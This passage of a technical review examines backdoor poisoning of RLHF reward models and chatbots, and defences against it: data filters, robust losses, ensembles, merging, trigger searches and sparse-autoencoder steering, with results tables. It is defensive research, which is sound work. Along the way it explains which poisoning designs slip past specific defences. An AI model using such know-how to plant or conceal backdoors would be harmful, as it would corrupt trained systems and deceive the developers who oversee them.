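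Clean-label poison is harder to catch because the labels are correct. Duan and colleagues tested six detectors on their altered image pairs. In the table, the area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean pairs a detector flags.

| What the detector examines | Method | Area under the ROC curve | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
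|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen picture | Isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the pictures | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the pictures | Isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Chosen picture's score | Clean reward model | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Margin | Clean reward model | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

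A clean reward model should score an altered picture low, because to the encoder the picture resembles something the prompt did not ask for. The reward-based detectors rely on this, and altered pictures did score lower on average, but seldom low enough to be among the most extreme 5%. The margin detector had the larger area under the curve of the two, but at the 5% cutoff it caught slightly less poison than flagging pairs at random would have.

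The best result in the table may also overstate how well the method works. One image model made all the poisoned pictures, while the clean ones came from 18 models, and Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may partly have been detecting the image model instead of the poison.

### What false alarms cost

Poisoned pairs are rare, so even a screen with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more clean pairs than poisoned ones. The table applies several detection rates to a dataset of 40,000 pairs, 200 of them poisoned.

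| Filter | False-alarm rate | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Poisoned pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture's score | 1% | 6 | 398 | 194 |
| Chosen picture's score | 5% | 17 | 1,990 | 183 |
| Mahalanobis distance, chosen picture | 5% | 48 | 1,990 | 152 |
| Margin, random label flips (the estimate above) | 5% | 72 | 1,990 | 128 |
| Perfect detector | 5% | 200 | 1,990 | 0 |

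With the score detector at 5%, a reviewer would read about 118 flagged pairs for every poisoned one. Even if the detector caught every poisoned pair, ten out of eleven flagged pairs would be clean. Reviewing would not help much against clean-label poison anyway, since people usually agree with its labels.

Deleting every pair that the filter flags would remove only 5% of the data, but the deleted pairs would not be a random sample. They would include honest judgements that most people disagree with, and pairs on unusual subjects, where the reward model may most need examples.

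The gain in safety may also be small. The ln(c/f) result implies that when honest pairs do not contain the trigger, the backdoor depends mainly on the number of flipped pairs, not their share, so cutting that number from 200 to 183 would hardly weaken it. It is unknown whether 128 flipped pairs would be enough for the backdoor to work, because Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack used 212.

### Existing defences against flipped labels

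Wu, Wang and colleagues tried four published defences on their own attacks, which flip labels to promote or demote one outcome and use no trigger:

- **Spectral filtering** removes the pairs that lie furthest along the main direction in which the embedded data vary.
- **Meta-Sift** trains and evaluates models repeatedly to pick out a clean part of the data.
- **Loss filtering** trains a reward model, deletes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again.
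- **ALIBI** adds random noise to the labels, so that no single one has much influence, and then uses Bayesian statistics to estimate what they were.

On the text reward model, with 0.3% of the labels flipped, the three defences that the researchers could run made no significant difference, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. Meta-Sift needed too much computation for a model of that size. ALIBI did best in the other settings. In product recommendation, with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a product and to about 40% for demoting one. It also helped in two of the three simulated robot tasks.

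Loss filtering failed even though the researchers let it delete 1.5 times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped. A real developer would not know how many pairs had been flipped. In the text experiment, the filter deleted about 135 pairs in an attempt to remove about 90 flipped ones.

This method would probably do even worse against a successful backdoor. Once the reward model has learned to give triggered pairs a margin of −2, its scores match their flipped labels, and the loss on each pair is only 0.13 (see the table in the first section). An honest annotator's mistake on an ordinary pair with a margin of +2 has a loss of 2.13. The filter would therefore delete honest mistakes first and keep the poisoned pairs. A reward-based filter avoids this problem only if its reward model was not trained on the poisoned data.

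### Keeping only the best pairs

A much stricter filter gave better results in Fu and colleagues' tests on chatbots trained with DPO. They tried it against their attack on answer quality, which poisoned 5% of about 62,000 preference pairs. They used a method called Superfilter to rank the pairs by an instruction-following score, then trained only on the top 10%. The table shows how many points the trigger took off the rating.

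| Quality attacked | Llama-3 8B, all data | Llama-3 8B, filtered | Qwen1.5-14B, all data | Qwen1.5-14B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 48.0 | 8.4 | 50.2 | 6.4 |
| Truthfulness | 14.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Honesty | 6.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Instruction following | 46.9 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 7.6 |

The filter may have removed most of the poison, but the comparison does not prove it. A random tenth of the data would contain about 310 poisoned pairs instead of about 3,100, and the model would train for a tenth as many steps. Fu and colleagues did not test a random tenth, so part of the improvement could come from using less data.

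The filter also suited this attack because the answers marked as chosen were poor. It might even strengthen Rando and Tramèr's attack. A harmful answer follows a harmful instruction more closely than a refusal does, so a score for instruction following could favour the poisoned pairs.

Fu and colleagues also tried screening the chatbots' finished answers with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text. This hardly changed the results. Llama-3 8B's helpfulness still fell by 47.5 points, compared with 48.0 without screening, probably because an answer can be unhelpful without being unsafe.

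Duan and colleagues also found, with pictures, that output filters work only when the attacker wants something the filter is already designed to detect. A safety filter called Q16 reduced the share of pictures that both showed blood and passed the filter from 62.1% to 3.9%, but only by rejecting three quarters of all the pictures, including 43 without blood. For the other five concepts, such as strawberries and glasses, neither of the two filters they tried lowered the rate by more than 2.7 percentage points.

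### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of finding the false labels, a developer can use a training loss designed to cope with them. One example, rDPO, is a variant of DPO that assumes every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the pair is about. If ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the usual loss for a margin m, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

When labels are wrong at random at the assumed rate, this equals, on average, the loss on the correct labels.

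A backdoor breaks the assumption because its false labels are concentrated on triggered pairs. Suppose that a share q of these pairs has flipped labels, and let m now be the margin in favour of the better answer. Averaged over the triggered pairs, the corrected loss is

[(1 − q − ε) ℓ(m) + (q − ε) ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

For any ε below one half, the second term, which favours the reversed ranking, has the larger weight whenever q is above one half. The correction can therefore change the size of the triggered margin but not its sign. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, q is 1. With ε at 5%, the correction then raises the weight on the reversed ranking from 1 to 1.06, which slightly strengthens the training towards the backdoor.

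Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With Llama 2 7B, the trigger lowered the ratings by an average of 30.0 points after DPO and 28.6 after rDPO. The fall was 22.7 points with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit. But the IPO model was less stable on prompts without the trigger, where poisoning shifted its helpfulness rating by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

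*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Methods of this kind give each preference pair an extra term that can absorb a label that conflicts with the reward model's prediction, and a penalty keeps most of these terms at zero. This suits scattered mistakes, which follow no consistent rule. A backdoor's labels are rare overall but consistent wherever the trigger appears, so the reward model can fit them without penalty by learning the trigger.

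Duan and colleagues make a related objection. They argue, without having tested it, that regularisation shrinks the effect of their altered pictures but the model still learns the direction of that effect from the ranking loss.

Some algorithms are designed for an attacker who can change a limited number of answers, rather than for random mistakes. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study training in which the algorithm can ask for new comparisons as it goes. Their defence raises the algorithm's estimates of reward by an amount that depends on how many answers the attacker can change, so that it keeps exploring options that false feedback has made look bad. They prove that the defence withstands any attacker within that limit and support the proof with simulations.

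The algorithm asks for the same comparison many times and averages the results, so an attacker who can change only a few answers has a limited effect. If people prefer the better option 88% of the time and the attacker can change 10 of 100 answers, the measured preference falls to 78% at worst, and the estimated margin falls from +2 to about +1.3. In most preference datasets, each pair has only one label, so changing that label reverses the recorded preference. The developer must also know roughly how many answers the attacker can change.

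### Ensembles trained on separate data

Training an ensemble on separate parts of the data ensures that each poisoned example can affect only one model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes the basic method for classifiers. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts according to its content, a model trains on each part, and the models vote. If 20 models all rank a pair correctly, an attacker has to change at least ten votes to force a tie, which takes at least ten poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

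This guarantee is too weak for the attacks described here. If 200 poisoned pairs fall at random into 20 parts, each part receives about ten, and in the worst case every model is corrupted. An ensemble may do better in practice. If a backdoor takes a roughly fixed number of examples to learn, ten may be too few for any of the models, and an attacker who needed 200 per model would have to supply about 4,000.

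*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on a chatbot, using Fu and colleagues' attack to plant mentions of a name or topic in its answers. The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data. The paper compared one OLMo-1B model trained on all the data with an ensemble of 20 models trained on separate parts of it. The table shows how much the share of answers containing the mention rose. Temperature controls how random the models' choice of words is.

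| Planted mention | One model, temperature 0.25 | Ensemble, temperature 0.25 | One model, temperature 0.8 | Ensemble, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |
| Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% | 5.7% |

The reduction is large, but it may not carry over to reward models. The 20 chatbots voted on every token, so a name appeared only if enough of them chose it at the same point in the sentence. Even if every chatbot would have mentioned Tesla somewhere, the name could have lost every vote because they placed it at different points. Reward models vote only on which of two answers is better, so if most of them have learned the backdoor, those models will vote the same way and decide the result.

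Grouping the data by who supplied it would give stronger protection than splitting it at random. In *SafeNet* (2022), organisations each train a model on their own data, and the models vote. An attacker who controls some of the organisations controls only their votes, and in some cases the ensemble withstood the poisoning of about 30% of the training data. The same approach could work for preference data. Wu, Wang and colleagues point to an open safety dataset whose 330,000 pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If the developer sorted the annotators into 20 groups and trained a reward model on each group's labels, those four could affect at most four of the 20 votes.

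Splitting the data among several reward models works better if the models vote than if their scores are averaged. The scale of a reward model's scores is not fixed, so one corrupted model can outweigh the others in an average. If 19 models give a margin of +2 and one gives −50, the average is −0.6, while the median stays at +2. The drawbacks are that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data and the developer has to run 20 reward models during policy training.

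A developer could also give more weight to groups that agree with a small set of trusted annotators. This should reduce the influence of people who are consistently careless or dishonest. But an attacker who flips labels only where a rare trigger appears would keep nearly full weight, and would keep a high trust score on an annotation platform for the same reason.

### When the trigger is known

A developer might learn the trigger from an informant, from a phrase that recurs in suspicious pairs, or from the trained model's internal activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder. The simplest response is to delete every pair that contains the trigger and train again. If that is impractical, the developer can add triggered pairs with correct labels. If the data contains 212 flipped pairs, adding 848 correct ones would bring the margin back to +1.39, according to the ln(c/f) formula.

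Fu and colleagues tested two repairs of this kind on chatbots that already had a backdoor. The first fine-tunes the chatbot to give normal answers to triggered prompts, so the defender must know the trigger. The second, negative preference optimisation, trains the chatbot to make the poisoned answers less likely, which requires having the poisoned data. The table shows the number of planted mentions in 8,552 answers for the four cases in which the poisoned models mentioned the name or topic most often.

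| Model and planted mention | Poisoned | After fine-tuning on normal answers | After negative preference optimisation | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, Trump | 7,397 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, immigration | 7,054 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, Starbucks | 8,340 | 135 | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, Trump | 7,125 | 26 | 0 | 33 |

Both methods removed nearly all the planted mentions. The zero counts under the second method are lower than the counts for unpoisoned models, so that method may have taught the chatbots to avoid the name or topic even where it was relevant.

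Knowing one wording of the trigger may not be enough to repair the model. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, the original trigger question lowered Llama-3 8B's helpfulness rating by 48.0 points, and six rewordings lowered it by 2.4 to 19.2 points. They did not test whether a repair aimed at the original wording also removes these weaker effects. For a trigger such as anger, a developer would need corrected pairs covering many ways of expressing it.

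### Merging models

Tong and colleagues propose defending backdoored judges with model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models into one network. They report that it cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. Developers already use merging to make one judge that can both score single answers and compare two.

A simplified example shows why merging could work and why the figure may overstate its effect. Suppose that a clean model scores answer A two points above answer B, and that a backdoored model adds three points to any answer containing "marigold". If only B contains the word, A's margin over B falls from +2 to −1. Averaging the backdoored model with the clean one halves the bonus, so the margin becomes +0.5. The ranking is correct again, so a test that counts only reversals would miss the backdoor, even though the trigger still reduces the margin by 1.5 points.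 Real networks are more complicated, and merging may remove more or less than half of the bonus.

Merging assumes that the other model does not share the backdoor. If the same dishonest annotator contributed to both training sets and both models learned the same three-point bonus, averaging them leaves the bonus at three points. Merging is therefore most useful when the models are trained on independent data.

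### General training for consistency

The paper that introduced backdoor consistency also proposed two ways to make reward models more consistent in general. Shen and colleagues evaluated both on the test with similar-looking instructions, such as the ones about RAM and ROM, but did not tailor them to its format. They did not include either method in the backdoor experiments in the paper's appendix.

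ConvexDA replaces each preference pair in the training data with a reworded variant. It makes five variants of the pair by replacing words in the answers with synonyms, represents them as points on a plane, and picks one at an outer corner of the set. This makes the wording of the training data more varied without increasing the amount of training.

RewardFusion changes how the finished model scores an answer. It looks for training examples that closely resemble the prompt and answer together, with a similarity above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. It then averages their scores, weighted by similarity:

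final score = Σ(similarity × score) / Σ(similarity)

The sums include the new answer itself, with a similarity of 1.

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| With ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% | 75.8% |
| With both | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | Not reported |

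Response consistency is the share of cases in which the model picks the right answer for an instruction, and instruction consistency is the share in which it picks the right instruction for an answer. Together, the two methods closed about an eighth of the gap in response consistency between the model and people.

ConvexDA would probably do little against a backdoor. It rewrites only the answers, so a trigger in the prompt stays. If the trigger is an ordinary word in an answer, ConvexDA may replace some copies of it with synonyms, but the false labels remain, and the reward model could learn to respond to the synonyms too. An invented word has no synonyms, so it would stay in place while the text around it varied, which might make it easier to learn.

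RewardFusion has a better chance, because similar examples without the trigger would dilute the trigger's effect. Suppose the lemon juice answer scores 2, and the windowsill answer should score 0 but gets 3 because it contains "marigold". If the search finds one training example with nearly the same windowsill answer, no trigger and a similarity of 0.96, the fused score is 3/1.96, or about 1.5. The lemon juice answer then ranks higher again if its score stays at 2.

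Two things could prevent this. The search may find poisoned training examples, which the reward model also scores too highly. And if no example passes the 0.95 threshold, the score does not change, which may be common when a policy generates new answers to new prompts. A test on Shen and colleagues' backdoored models would show whether these problems do prevent it, and would need no new training.

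### Reward models that search for their own failures

A newer method, REFORM, uses the reward model to find its own errors. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, begin with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step they take its most likely next tokens and choose one that gives a low reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. They also do the reverse, using a model trained to write bad answers to find ones that score too highly. They keep the variants that the reward model ranks wrongly, label them correctly and retrain the reward model.

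They generate variants only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, about 2,100 pairs in the Anthropic harmlessness data, because earlier work found such pairs to be the most influential. They test robustness by altering answers in four ways, none of which is a planted trigger: padding them, repeating harmful phrases, putting harmful words in capitals and misspelling them. They report that robustness improves by 35% to 45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

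REFORM might find a trigger in an answer if the trigger is a common word, because it searches for bad answers with high scores, and a backdoored reward model raises the scores of bad answers that contain the trigger. It would then add correctly labelled pairs with the trigger in the worse answer, which is the correction needed according to the theory. But the search covers only tokens that are already likely under the language model, so it would probably never try a rare or invented word.

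The method is less likely to repair a backdoor whose trigger is in the prompt, because the search changes only the answers. It might select the poisoned pairs, since a model that has learned the backdoor has a low loss on them. Even then, each new pair keeps one of the original answers with its original label. In a poisoned pair, the harmless answer is marked as rejected and the harmful one as chosen, so a new pair would compare either two harmless answers or two harmful ones. Neither comparison teaches the reward model to prefer the harmless answer when the trigger is present.

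## Finding and repairing a backdoor in a trained reward model

A developer who has trained or downloaded a reward model can look for a backdoor in the model itself. For a downloaded model this may be the only option, because the training data are often unavailable. The search is difficult mainly because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have searched for unknown triggers mostly in chatbots and text classifiers, while the most detailed study of repairing a reward model started from a trigger that was already public.

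### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five poisoned chatbots. The organisers built each chatbot from LLaMA-2 7B using Rando and Tramèr's attack, with a different trigger for each. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per chatbot, aiming to make its answers as harmful as possible when the string followed any question.

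The organisers scored entries with a reward model trained on the same harmlessness data without the poison. They added each submitted string to about 2,300 private test questions, collected the chatbot's answers and averaged their reward scores. A team's total was the sum of its five averages, and the lowest total won. The last column of the table shows how much of the planted triggers' effect each entry achieved.

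| Strings added to the questions | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The bottom four of the 12 valid entries achieved less than a fifth of the effect. But an entry could score well without finding the real trigger. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the chatbot with the first trigger, the winning team submitted a string that shared no token with the trigger but made the chatbot's answers even more harmful (−7.1 on average, compared with −5.2). A developer who found and blocked that string would leave the backdoor in place.

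The teams also had far more help than a developer usually would. They knew that every chatbot was poisoned and what the planted behaviour was. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's full attack worked. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

Having five related chatbots to compare probably helped the entrants most. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The top two entrants reasoned that poisoned training would shift the embeddings of a trigger's tokens unusually far, and only in the chatbot with that trigger. For each chatbot, the winning team kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in all four others. For four of the chatbots, this cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens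 to between 33 and 62 candidates. Fifty candidates can form about 310 million five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

A developer with a single suspect reward model cannot make this comparison. The third-placed team managed without it, but guided its search with harmful answers from a chatbot that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned earlier.

### Later searches in chatbots and classifiers

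*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this help. Its benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models is for a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and does not know whether the model is poisoned. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that jailbreak the model in general, much like the winning team's string in the competition.

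A simpler method inserted each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. It recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had added that trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on a list of candidates. Compiling a list that includes the trigger is much harder if the trigger is a phrase instead of a single token.

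Trigger inversion tries to construct the trigger by working backwards from the behaviour it causes. A typical method adds a candidate pattern to clean examples and adjusts the pattern until the model gives the suspected output for most of them. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested such methods on sets of clean and poisoned models that the competing teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) state in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds.

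In 15 of the 17 rounds with listed results, the best team's area under the ROC curve for telling poisoned models from clean ones was at least 0.91. A method can score this well without recovering the exact trigger. One of the most successful methods for text, PICCOLO, looks for likely trigger words and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the round on large language models, but that result may not carry over to reward models. The backdoors in that round made the model write a fixed piece of text, and Purdue University's method, BAIT, searched for that text instead of the trigger. A reward model outputs only a score, so there is no planted text to find.

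Reese and colleagues also describe the limits of trigger inversion. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computation and needs careful tuning. It works poorly when several triggers cause the same behaviour or when a trigger looks like ordinary data, as the angry phrases in *GREAT* and the word "fruit" in BadReward do. Clean models can also have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which leads to false alarms. The programme's other main approach, searching the weights for statistical anomalies, worked best on small models and when the defender had other models for reference.

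*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A search can change a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but words can't be adjusted in such small steps. Some words also push a model towards an answer for good reason, as "magnificent" does in a film review, so a search can mistake them for triggers.

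Their method builds a phrase one token at a time, keeps the best 20 candidates at each length and penalises those that resemble ordinary examples of the target answer. They tested it on five poisoned copies of a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One word of the three-word trigger was among the top five single tokens for every copy. The full phrase ranked first or second for the two copies whose three-token results they report. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which presents another method for classifiers, found that several earlier methods could recover a one-token trigger in some settings, but that they fell furthest behind the new method on a three-token phrase.

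Another approach is to let the suspect model write text without a prompt, in the hope that it reproduces some of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The approach cannot work on an ordinary reward model, which does not generate text.

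### Searching a reward model without knowing the trigger

No published study appears to have run such a blind search on a reward model. In some respects it should be easier than searching a chatbot. The defender could take preference pairs with reliable labels and look for a string that, when added to the prompts, makes the model score the rejected answers above the preferred ones. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network, whereas a chatbot generates its answer token by token.

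The defender could also use the reward model's gradients directly, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did to find sensitive words in answers. The third-placed team in the competition could not do this because the reward model scored text that the chatbot had already written, and gradients do not pass through the writing step. The team had to use the probability of harmful answers instead.

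False alarms would probably be the main problem. Unpoisoned reward models reverse many rankings under paraphrases and appended phrases, so a powerful search might find a string that disrupts a clean model's rankings. In the competition, random strings lowered the first chatbot's average score on the validation questions from 2.8 to −0.5, while its planted trigger lowered it to −12.1. A defender would have to run the same search on comparable clean reward models to learn what size of effect is unusual.

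To cover answer-side backdoors, the defender would have to repeat the search with candidate triggers in the worse answer. A search over short strings would still miss a trigger such as a tone or writing style.

### From activations to sparse features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) examined how a known trigger acts inside a reward model. It used the model that Rando and Tramèr had published, which was trained on preference data that was 10% poisoned.

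As a reward model reads text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A network usually spreads many concepts across the same numbers, so a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It converts the activations h into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

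z = ReLU(Wh + b)

rebuilt h = Vz + c

Here W, V, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the features)

where the second term pushes most features to zero. The study used a variant of this design with 16,384 features. Its main experiments took activations from the twelfth layer and averaged each feature over the tokens of an answer. The trigger was in the prompt, so these averages excluded the trigger itself and reflected only its influence on how the network read the answer.

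To detect the backdoor, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the two answers on each feature. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the examples to recognise from these differences whether the trigger had reversed the ranking, and tested it on the rest. They also trained an identical network on raw activations and a third on principal components, which summarise the main directions in which the raw activations vary. In the table, AUC is the area under the ROC curve, on a scale from 0 to 100.

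| Input to the detector | Harmlessness, accuracy | Harmlessness, AUC | TruthfulQA, accuracy | TruthfulQA, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 54.3% | 61.1 | 88.7% | 96.1 |
| Principal components | 34.5% | 32.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sparse features | 92.7% | 98.2 | 99.3% | 100.0 |

The sparse features clearly contain a strong signal. But the comparison may be unfair to the other inputs, because the detector using principal components did much worse than guessing, which should not happen.

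The data split could explain this. Each preference pair probably appeared twice, once with the trigger and once without, and the paper describes a random split without saying that both versions were kept in the same set. A detector might memorise the untriggered version during training and then mislabel the nearly identical triggered version in the test set as untriggered. The same problem could have lowered the results for raw activations.

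TrojAI's experiments also suggest that raw activations can reveal a trigger. Researchers in the programme trained linear probes, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its activations, on poisoned language models. With the best layer for each backdoor, the probes' area under the curve had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The task was easier because each input ended at the trigger and the probes used the activations from that point. TrojAI researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on a clean and a poisoned question-answering model, without using knowledge of the trigger, and found no feature they could link to it.

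Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose the detector for the harmlessness data wrongly flags 7.3% of clean pairs, in line with its overall error rate. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the detector would raise about 730 false alarms for every triggered prompt. This might be acceptable during policy training, where the developer could skip every flagged prompt and lose about 7% of the clean ones. The detector needs two answers to each prompt but does not need to know which is better.

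### Two ways to correct the scores

The study's first repair, feature steering, suppresses features that the trigger activates too strongly. The researchers calculated each feature's average activation with and without the trigger and selected the 200 whose average rose most with the trigger, about 1.2% of the total. When the model scores an answer, the method reduces these features almost to zero, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the later layers. The baseline, raw-activation steering, subtracts the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations.

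The second repair, residual correction, leaves the network unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to its score:

corrected score = original score + (weighted sum of the normalised features) + constant

The researchers trained the weights with two penalties. For each triggered pair, the penalty is max(0, 1 − corrected margin), which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. For each clean pair, it is 0.05 times the sum of the two squared adjustments, which discourages changes to scores that were already sound.

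The test used only pairs that the model judged correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. The model's accuracy before repair was therefore 100% on the clean pairs and 0% on the triggered ones.

| Repair | Harmlessness, triggered pairs restored | Harmlessness, clean pairs still right | TruthfulQA, triggered pairs restored | TruthfulQA, clean pairs still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-activation steering | 0.8% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
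| Steering 200 random features | 14.1% | 95.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Steering the 200 selected features | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Residual correction, raw activations | 14.0% | 96.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Residual correction, sparse features | 21.3% | 97.7% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Suppressing random features restored 14.1% of the preferences, so disturbing the activations is enough to undo some reversals. Suppressing the selected features restored 81 percentage points more, which is good evidence that they carry much of the backdoor's effect.

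Residual correction worked well on TruthfulQA but poorly on the harmlessness data. An adjustment that responded only to the trigger would add the same amount to both answers' scores and leave the margin unchanged, so the correction must also depend on which answer is better. TruthfulQA probably makes this easy, because the method could learn the difference in style between the dataset's correct and wrong answers, a shortcut that the harmlessness data would not offer. These results are for one fixed setting, and longer training changed the balance between restored and clean pairs.

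Steering also introduces errors on ordinary prompts. Out of 10,000 clean harmlessness pairs, the poisoned model would judge about 7,390 correctly, and steering would reverse about 325 of those judgements. Steering might also correct some mistakes, but the test excluded pairs the model had misjudged before steering.

On RewardBench 2, a broader test, steering against the backdoor barely changed the poisoned model's accuracy, from 41.8% to 41.3%, but that model had little ability to lose. Steering against paraphrases reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned Skywork model with 4 billion parameters from 83.0% to 59.6%. Steering may therefore harm a strong reward model.

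### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

A feature that reliably responds to a trigger may have little influence on what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and control separately in language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. Detection was measured with F1, which reaches 1 when a feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else.

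In the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the German trigger had an F1 of 0.946. But removing the features linked to that trigger reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in German by at most 2 percentage points. Removing the corresponding features for the French trigger led to a reduction of 38 points.

The autoencoder's training text also mattered. About 0.02% of it originally contained a trigger. When Antoun and colleagues raised this to 1%, removing the French features reduced the language switching by 79 points instead of 38. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot add text containing it, so the autoencoder may have no clear feature for it. The reward-model study may not have needed such additions, since it trained its autoencoders on Anthropic's dataset, whose public version should not contain the trigger.

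### Would the repair work on an unknown trigger?

The reward-model study shows that sparse features can largely undo one known backdoor in one model. The detector and both repairs learned from examples containing that trigger and were tested on examples containing the same trigger.

A developer who knows the trigger word can simply delete it from every prompt before scoring. The test included only pairs that the model had judged correctly without the trigger, so deletion would restore the correct judgement on 100% of them. It would also leave prompts without the word unchanged. Steering restored 95.1% and caused the model to misjudge some pairs without the trigger. Steering could still be the better method if it worked on misspellings or rewordings that a text filter would miss, but the study did not test this.

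An appendix to the study tests whether the methods work on unseen changes. The researchers ran this test on an unpoisoned Skywork model, using newly worded phrases of praise and warning, and paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o. Neither change involves a backdoor, so the appendix provides no evidence about whether the methods work on unseen triggers.

| Result on the Skywork model | Familiar phrases | New phrases | Familiar paraphraser | New paraphraser |
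|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 93.9% | 83.1% | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| Preferences restored by steering | 25.2% | 30.7% | 29.5% | 17.8% |
| Preferences restored by residual correction | 81.3% | 68.7% | 20.5% | 17.8% |

The methods partly worked on the new inputs. But detection accuracy fell by 22 points when only the paraphrasing model changed, so performance on a completely different trigger is hard to predict.

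A second appendix describes a test on a mixture of backdoored pairs, paraphrases and added phrases. A single detector reached 93.6% accuracy on this mixture, and steering restored 78.0% of the preferences in the harmlessness data. The developer would not need to know which of the three problems had affected a pair. However, the training examples contained the trigger, and the paper leaves detection without prior knowledge of the trigger to future work.

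Researchers could test this more directly with several poisoned reward models. They could plant a second, known trigger in a copy of each model, use it to select the features to suppress, and test whether suppressing them also disables the original trigger. The method would work only if different triggers use some of the same features. Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared some features in their larger model but not in the smaller one.

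The method might already help a developer who has examples of a failure but does not know which word caused it. The developer would need one set of prompts that cause the failure and a similar set that do not. When the researchers scored each token by how much it contributed to the suspicious features, the trigger word was consistently among the top three. However, they had used the known trigger to select those features, so they did not test the method on an unknown trigger.

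A successful repair also does not prove the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a method can lower the attack success rate without ruling out remaining weaknesses. They add that TrojAI had little opportunity to study backdoors introduced during RLHF.

### Using the features to clean preference data

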